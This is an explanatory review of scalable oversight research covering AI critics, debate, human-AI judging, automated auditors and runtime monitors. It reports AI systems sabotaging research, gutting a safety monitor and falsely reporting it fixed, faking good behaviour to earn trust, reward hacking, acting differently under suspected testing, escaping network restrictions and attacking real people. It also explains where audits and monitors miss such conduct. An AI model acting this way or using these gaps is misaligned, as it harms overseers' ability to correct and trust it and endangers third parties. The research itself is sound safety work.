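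Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than those who worked alone. People had written some of the summaries to mislead readers, and assisted labellers found the intended flaw in these 50% more often. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. This is encouraging because assistance will only stay useful if it improves as flaws become harder to find.

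Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to state an answer's flaws catching up with their ability to tell that the answer is flawed. Large models therefore probably detect some flaws that they do not put into words, and a person who reads only the critiques will not learn about them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to computer code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Critiques of code are hard to grade when nobody knows what is wrong with it, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers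 trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

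Teams of human reviewers and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Each reviewer received the model's comments in advance and could delete, edit or add to them. Reviewers often deleted comments but less often added new ones, so if CriticGPT missed a bug, the team may well have missed it too.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they had people review the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference arises because the reviews with critiques covered only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, though this filtering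 is itself useful. CriticGPT had been trained on code, but most of these tasks did not involve it.

The study did not include training a new assistant on the improved ratings, which would have been expensive. Better bug-finding might not lead to a better assistant if the critic has consistent biases that people adopt. A critic that failed to report one kind of flaw, by accident or as sabotage, would be especially harmful because nothing in its output would look wrong. Planted bugs are a good check for this, though they have the usual limits of tests with known answers. The programs used to test CriticGPT were also short compared with the codebases that agents work on today.

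### Breaking a task into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Recursive reward modelling applies this idea repeatedly. People first train a model on a task they can judge alone, such as summarising a chapter. They then use its chapter summaries to rate summaries of whole books, and those ratings train a model for the harder task. That model could help people rate something harder still, perhaps a comparison of everything written on a subject. In 2022 OpenAI called recursive reward modelling its main direction for AI-assisted evaluation. Another of its examples was a model that browsed the web for quotes and links so that people could check facts. In iterated amplification, a similar method, a person answers a hard question with the help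 of several copies of a model, the developer trains a new model to imitate the result, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model.

Errors accumulate as the number of parts grows. If a conclusion depends on ten parts, and people judge each part correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, they will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. People can also judge every part correctly and still miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. For example, every chapter summary may be accurate while the book summary leaves out that the narrator has been lying throughout. Bowkis and colleagues add that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

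There is less experimental evidence for long chains of assistance than for single steps. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether it would work. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied chains of overseers in four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Engels and colleagues found that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

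### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to examine a large argument without reading all of it. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which model said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning. People could not judge every training debate, so a reward model would learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a user can skip the debate and take a model's opening answer, since the model should have learned to open with something it can defend.

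Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to make a false claim fit with many true ones, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64. The correct number is 18, but the judge does not know this and has no time to check all 64 numbers. Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks the half with the wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

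| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 (19 primes) | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 (8 primes) | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 (4 primes) | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 (2 primes) | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 (1 prime) | 1 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 (1 prime) | 1 and 0 | 49 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. The judge has checked only six additions and one number. A range of a billion numbers would have taken only about 30 splits. If Alice had said 18 and given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong half to point to.

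Irving and colleagues generalise the example with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can carry out only fairly short computations, and who hears no objections from an opponent, can settle questions whose answers are quick to check once somebody supplies the evidence, as with a completed sudoku. These questions make up the class NP. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who wins a long board game with perfect play, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because real models don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

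"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Given six pixels chosen at random, a program identified the digit 59.4% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels. The players could only reveal genuine pixels, whereas debaters in an ordinary debate can make false statements.

The prime-counting debate also depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong. A dishonest debater can instead offer a long, plausible argument with an error that neither side can locate, which is called an obfuscated argument. The original theory avoids this problem by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for some debates. Its rules give the side arguing for the correct answer the better expected score even when that side can do only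 limited computation.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal more directly with obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is only about 37%, and the dishonest prover cannot name a step whose estimate is clearly wrong. An honest prover with a correct but equally fragile argument would have the same difficulty, so the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates.

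Even with a sound protocol, a developer would need good human input and some guarantee that the models try out the relevant arguments during training for debate to reward the right behaviour, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper's case for aligning the resulting model also requires training to continue while the model is in use, and it applies only to low-stakes settings.

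### Experiments with human and model judges

Early tests with language used multiple-choice questions about long stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Short debates did not make judges more accurate. Later studies let the debaters consult a story that the judge could not see, and debate then beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So part of the benefit seems to have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge lacked, rather than from helping the judge reason about something difficult.

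Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

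The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to the average. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after members read debates and before they discussed them together. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real effect more plausible. The discussion did not improve accuracy further. Combining judges' separate verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%.

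The same debates helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not a statistically significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could add little.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps an AI judge. In their version of debate, a strong model writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. They compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer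 wrong ones.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on a debate. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. At least on problems of this kind, then, debate without training may use more computation than a single critique for little added benefit.

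Neither study trained its debaters to win, although in theory that training should make them honest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

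Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because it is hard to stop training at the right moment.

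The critic also cheated. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Word limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. Allowing the solver a rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond mathematics, where a disputed step is either valid or not.

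### Comparing the person, the model and the pair

Testing whether a model's assistance helps people requires questions that they can't answer reliably but someone else can. In a method called sandwiching, non-experts work with a model, and researchers check the results against experts' answers. Researchers need to score the person alone, the model alone and the two together. If the pair beats the person alone but not the model alone, the person may have just copied the model.

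Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022, and people paired with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which could explain why the pairs did better.

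A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60%. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. By deferring to the model on the other 80% of questions, the person scores 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. The advantage over the model alone disappears as models come to know everything the person knows.

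Recchia and colleagues chose questions that required specialist knowledge. They told 192 participants that the model, a version of GPT-4 with 75% accuracy on these questions, was usually but not always correct. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants searched the web to check the model's long answers, with or without research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

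Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. Teams usually outperformed both partners when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a bad sign for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, though accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. The model's score measures its accuracy when it is trying to answer correctly. Someone who always defers would do well with that model, but would have no protection against one that answers test questions honestly and misleads on the questions that matter.

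### Persuasion and deference

Debate depends on the better argument tending to persuade the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on an early idea, faulty logic, jargon or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

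Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, and told the debaters to use them. The result shows that people are susceptible to such tricks, but not how often trained debaters would discover them. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a trick. Of those, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed for each, so some of this gap may reflect how hard the stories were.

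People also defer to machines that give no argument. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer who deletes CriticGPT's bad comments but does not look for further bugs avoids the first error but makes the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

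Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments, as some have proposed for courtroom judges. In their study, participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But more careful people may be more inclined to look at physical evidence, so researchers would need another experiment to find out whether directing everyone's attention to it would help.

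Asking the AI to explain itself is a less dependable remedy. Explanations can make people rely on a system more, whether or not it is right. They reduce over-reliance when checking the system's output is easier than solving the problem alone, as with the number 49 at the end of the prime-counting debate. This is much less true of an argument with 100 steps.

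## AI auditors that test models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge its overall behavior, whereas critique and debate help a person judge a single piece of work. A model may behave well in thousands of conversations and badly in a handful. People can't hold that many conversations, so developers give much of the testing to an AI auditor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring, and acknowledges that each method has limitations.

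### How an audit with Petri works

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that has been part of its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit begins with a person's concern, for example that a model might use blackmail to preserve its goals. The person describes a situation to explore in a short text called a seed instruction. In Anthropic's example, the target model plays "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. To test this by hand, a researcher would have to write the emails, build the tools for reading them, run the model and go through the results.

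In Petri, an AI auditor runs most of the test. It makes a plan and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It then writes the user's messages, invents tools such as an email search, and makes up the results when the target model uses them, so any file the target "deletes" is not real. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other behaviour, and researchers read the transcripts with the worst scores.

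Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. These scores are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds give a model a chance to misbehave. A single transcript in which a model lies to its user is informative regardless of the model's average score.

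An auditor can also investigate why a model does something. Anthropic had Petri place models in fictional organisations, give them routine tasks such as summarising documents, and hide evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic then varied one feature of the scenario at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 out of 1 for whistleblowing in the original scenario. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, which fell to less than 0.05 when its instructions no longer encouraged it to act independently. Some models tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, an audit partly measures how a model reacts to a dramatic plot, which it may rarely encounter in use.

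Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two different auditors ran each seed and three judge models scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target model. Anthropic later connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would regard the results as neutral. Other researchers use Petri too, including Chen and colleagues, who used it as a final check on the remedies their automated researchers had found.

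The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. In one round, it found no model that started sabotage unprompted. When models had to continue work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

Petri mostly looks for subtle misbehaviour in invented situations. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a tool that uses real cases of misuse to audit agents that work through a computer's command line. Its auditor plays a malicious user. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors either refuse this role or fail to get the target to do the harmful work, which makes target models look safer than they are. Safety training can therefore make a model worse at auditing.

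Rare behaviour is also difficult for auditors to find. In 2026 OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites the incident as a reason to let outside assessors work inside AI companies. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviour with a system built on Petri. The auditor received only a general description of each of four steps in the incident and had to invent scenarios that would bring out the behaviour. The number of trials needed varied widely between steps. An auditor needs ten trials on average to see a behaviour that appears in one trial out of ten, and 1,000 to see one that appears in one out of 1,000. The researchers also knew which behaviours to look for because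 the incident had already happened, an advantage that a developer testing a new model does not have.

### Planting flaws for auditors to find

When an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and another investigates it without knowing the flaw. Anthropic first ran the game with four human teams. The researchers had taught the target model about errors that reward models make and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

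People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start over any number of times, so researchers can calculate its success rate. Anthropic tested three kinds of auditing agent this way in July 2025.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Name the hidden goal of the model from the human teams' game | 13% of single runs; 42% after combining many runs |
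| Test builder | Build a test that separates models with a given flaw from models without it | Worked in 88% of runs |
| Broad prober | Find ten planted behaviours without knowing what they are | Found seven |

The investigator often fixated on its first idea. Running many copies in parallel helped because they started with different approaches. With a success rate of 13%, ten independent runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but something must then pick it out from the wrong ones. The test builder failed mainly on subtle or rare behaviours. The broad prober produced many transcripts that were only possibly worrying, and a person had to review them. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the measured success rate may be too high.

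In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 flawed models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties, and installed each in four ways. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, because models that had learned it from synthetic documents initially admitted it in response to about half of the test questions. An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Even under this generous rule, the agent succeeded in only about 37% of runs when all it could do was talk to the model, and in just over half with the best tools.

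The agent easily found flaws that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but missed those that depend on context. For example, one model gave gushing feedback only to people from Anthropic, so an auditor that never mentioned Anthropic saw nothing unusual. One tool solved this by having the target model write the user's messages itself. The target's training conversations had included Anthropic staff, so it wrote messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, then responded with effusive praise.

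Tools that worked well by themselves often did not help the agent much. The agent might use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation, or follow a false lead from the tool. Sometimes it saw the planted behaviour but took it for an incidental quirk. A developer should therefore test the whole auditor, because judging it by how well each tool works alone would overestimate its ability.

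### A blind test with three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the auditing procedure Anthropic uses before a release. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. Petri audited these three models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

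Bowman identified all five correctly, with over 97% confidence for each saboteur. In one transcript, the auditor asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur changed the monitor's detection functions so that they found nothing, and reported that it had fixed the monitor.

Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored the individual transcripts correctly in almost every case, but aggregating the results hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the overall average is about 2.08, and the difference is easy to miss. Bowman found the sabotage by opening the highest-scoring transcripts.

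The test was easy in some ways, because the saboteurs concealed nothing and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. It was also unusually hard in one way, because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with a released model. The result is good evidence that this kind of audit can catch open sabotage if a person reads the transcripts, but little evidence about whether it can catch a model that hides its aims.

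### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A success rate on model organisms applies to ordinary models only if the flaws in both are about equally hard to find. They may not be, because difficulty depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned the same behaviour from example conversations. A natural flaw may arise by accident over months of training on many tasks, so it may not resemble either kind of planted flaw.

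Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. Compared with the original model, these models kept 86% of their chat quality but scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when an auditor asked them to explain a decision. In a separate set of 19 models, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words revealed the planted trait more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Auditing tools may therefore work better on undamaged models.

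The error can also go the other way. Training on synthetic documents left traces in some models' internal activity that pointed directly to the planted trait, and a real flaw might leave no such trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose averaging the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(flawed)

The flaw is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. A researcher looks for a value in between at which the model still shows the flaw but otherwise behaves like the original. This makes the model more realistic in general, though the researcher still chose the flaw.

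Auditors have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's broad prober, for example, found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into a state that its release document calls "spiritual bliss". These discoveries don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other such flaws the auditors missed.

### When the target model suspects a test

Model organisms also tend to behave the same way whether or not they are being audited. Ordinary models may behave differently during an audit, which is the main threat to the validity of audits. Anthropic reports in *Petri 2.0* that many capable models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

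A model can also notice a test without acting on it. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to measure how often awareness of a test affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results. The readings connected this awareness with a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

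There is some evidence that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the change is large. An auditor that revealed the test to Fable 5.2 in a similar way could miss most of the cheating.

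Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models they tested handled these situations less well in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and telling it something false about this worsened them. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. A model that believes a test measures persistence might, for example, push past a warning it would otherwise respect.

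These findings are compatible. The line peralice added mentioned a test but also hinted at what the test measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the hint. If the perceived purpose of a test matters most, a developer deciding how far to trust an audit would need to know what the model thinks the test is for, as well as how often it suspects one.

Bad behaviour in an audit remains informative even if the model suspects a test, because a model that mistakes real victims for simulated ones may harm them. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked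 even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, someone in an invented scenario pressed one of the saboteurs to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. Only its written reasoning revealed this motive, so a judge that saw only its actions would have given it a good score. That kind of evidence may become scarcer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

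### Making scenarios more realistic

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove clues that let a model recognize a test. Some clues are inherent to the scenario. For example, an auditor testing whether a model abuses authority has to give it authority, however unusual that may look. Other clues are avoidable, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person, tools that contradict each other, or an obviously planted temptation. Anthropic rewrote the seeds with specific names, places and background so that the auditor had less to make up. It also added a classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten.

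On Claude models, the new seeds and the classifier together reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. The seeds alone reduced it by 22% and the classifier alone by 37%. Anthropic measured only what models said about being tested. It expects that unspoken awareness fell too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

Realism also had a drawback. Anthropic made temptations less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with mundane material, but some target models then missed them. This is probably why several models scored lower on taking drastic action on their own initiative. A developer who looked only at the scores could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the models.

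Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that the target model has in real use, so the auditor has less to invent, though it still has to make up the users and their problems. As a useful complement, Hsu and Arnesen suggest comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use and tracking the difference. This can show how misleading a test is, but a developer can't make the full comparison until people have started using the model.

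### How much a clean audit shows

Suppose an auditor holds 2,100 conversations with a model, about as many as in the blind test, and finds no sabotage. A model that sabotages one in 700 such conversations would still pass about 5% of the time, since (1 − 1/700)^2100 is about 0.05. A clean audit of this size therefore cannot rule out that rate, which would mean more than 1,400 cases in a million conversations. The calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the judge recognises every case.

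How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit would catch a flawed model. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm and the developer initially puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 10%. If the audit catches 80% of flawed models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2% (0.02/0.92). If it catches only 10%, because the model would recognise the test and hide the flaw, the chance is still about 9% (0.09/0.99). The transcripts could look identical in both cases. Experiments with model organisms help estimate the catch rate, but mostly for flaws that the model does not actively hide during a test.

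The auditor and the judge make different kinds of mistakes. If the judge gives a bad transcript a low score, a person or another judge can score the saved transcript again, and if it gives a harmless transcript a high score, someone wastes time reading it. People can make mistakes too. peralice at first thought automatic graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's own account of its solutions sounded convincing, but found on closer inspection that the account was false.

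If an auditor doesn't think of the scenario that would expose a problem, there is no transcript of it to check. Treutlein and colleagues found an example after their test. When they gave one saboteur model the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert security holes into Anthropic's code. Bowman, the auditor, had not found this evidence during the test, and rescoring the conversations could not have revealed it because nobody had tried that prompt.

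Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. If one of these models tried to protect a new model, the sabotage would be harder to detect in an auditor than in a judge. A judge would have to score bad behaviour too low in transcripts that a person might read. An auditor could avoid situations likely to reveal flaws, and every transcript would still look like an honest attempt, so reading more of them would not help much. A developer could instead test the auditor on planted flaws, provided it did not recognise the test, or have an unrelated model audit the same target and compare the findings.

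## AI monitors that watch models during training and use

An AI monitor reviews what a model does in situations that arise during training or use, so it can catch behaviour that doesn't appear in the test situations auditors invent. Nearly everything it reviews is harmless, and there is far too much of it for people to read. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, cites a researcher who studied the break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that people can't realistically monitor agents without more AI.

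### What a monitor reads and who responds

A monitor is usually a language model with instructions about what to look for. According to AISI, developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and written planning, alongside ordinary network security. Some newer monitors use the target model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes each word.

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests, and the agent deletes the slowest ones. The record of its actions contains the deletion and a message telling the user that the tests now take half the time. In its written reasoning, the agent may have said that removing a few tests would be the easiest way to reach the target. Its internal activity may show that it treated the deletion as cheating, even if it never wrote that.

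| What the monitor reads | What this consists of | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Commands, their results and messages to users | The purpose of a step that looks ordinary by itself |
| Written reasoning | Text the model writes on the way to an answer or action | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Internal activity | Numbers computed inside the network | Anything that the tool for interpreting the numbers gets wrong |

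A monitor can simply score how suspicious a session looks, and the developer decides what each score triggers. A score of 40 out of 100 might send the session to an archive, 75 might send it to a human reviewer, and 95 might stop the agent immediately. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes detection as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review. The behaviour to detect includes honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

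A monitor that blocks actions has to be fast, because the agent must wait while the monitor checks them. An alert can arrive hours later, which is soon enough for a misleading report that nobody has used yet but too late for an attack on someone's computer. AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in its own security tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October: real-time monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and a review of how it designs the tests.

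Who responds to an alert depends on whose behaviour caused it. If a customer is using a model to commit fraud, the developer can suspend the account. If an agent has exceeded its instructions, an engineer can stop it, revoke its passwords and check for damage. During training, the alert goes to researchers, who can fix a task that rewards cheating. Monitors can also check whether AI agents doing research cheated to get their results, which would invalidate those results.

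### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose a monitor reviews a million sessions, 10 of which are harmful. If it flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

The assumption that harm is this rare is not extreme. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found misbehaviour in fewer than 100 of every million outputs reviewed.

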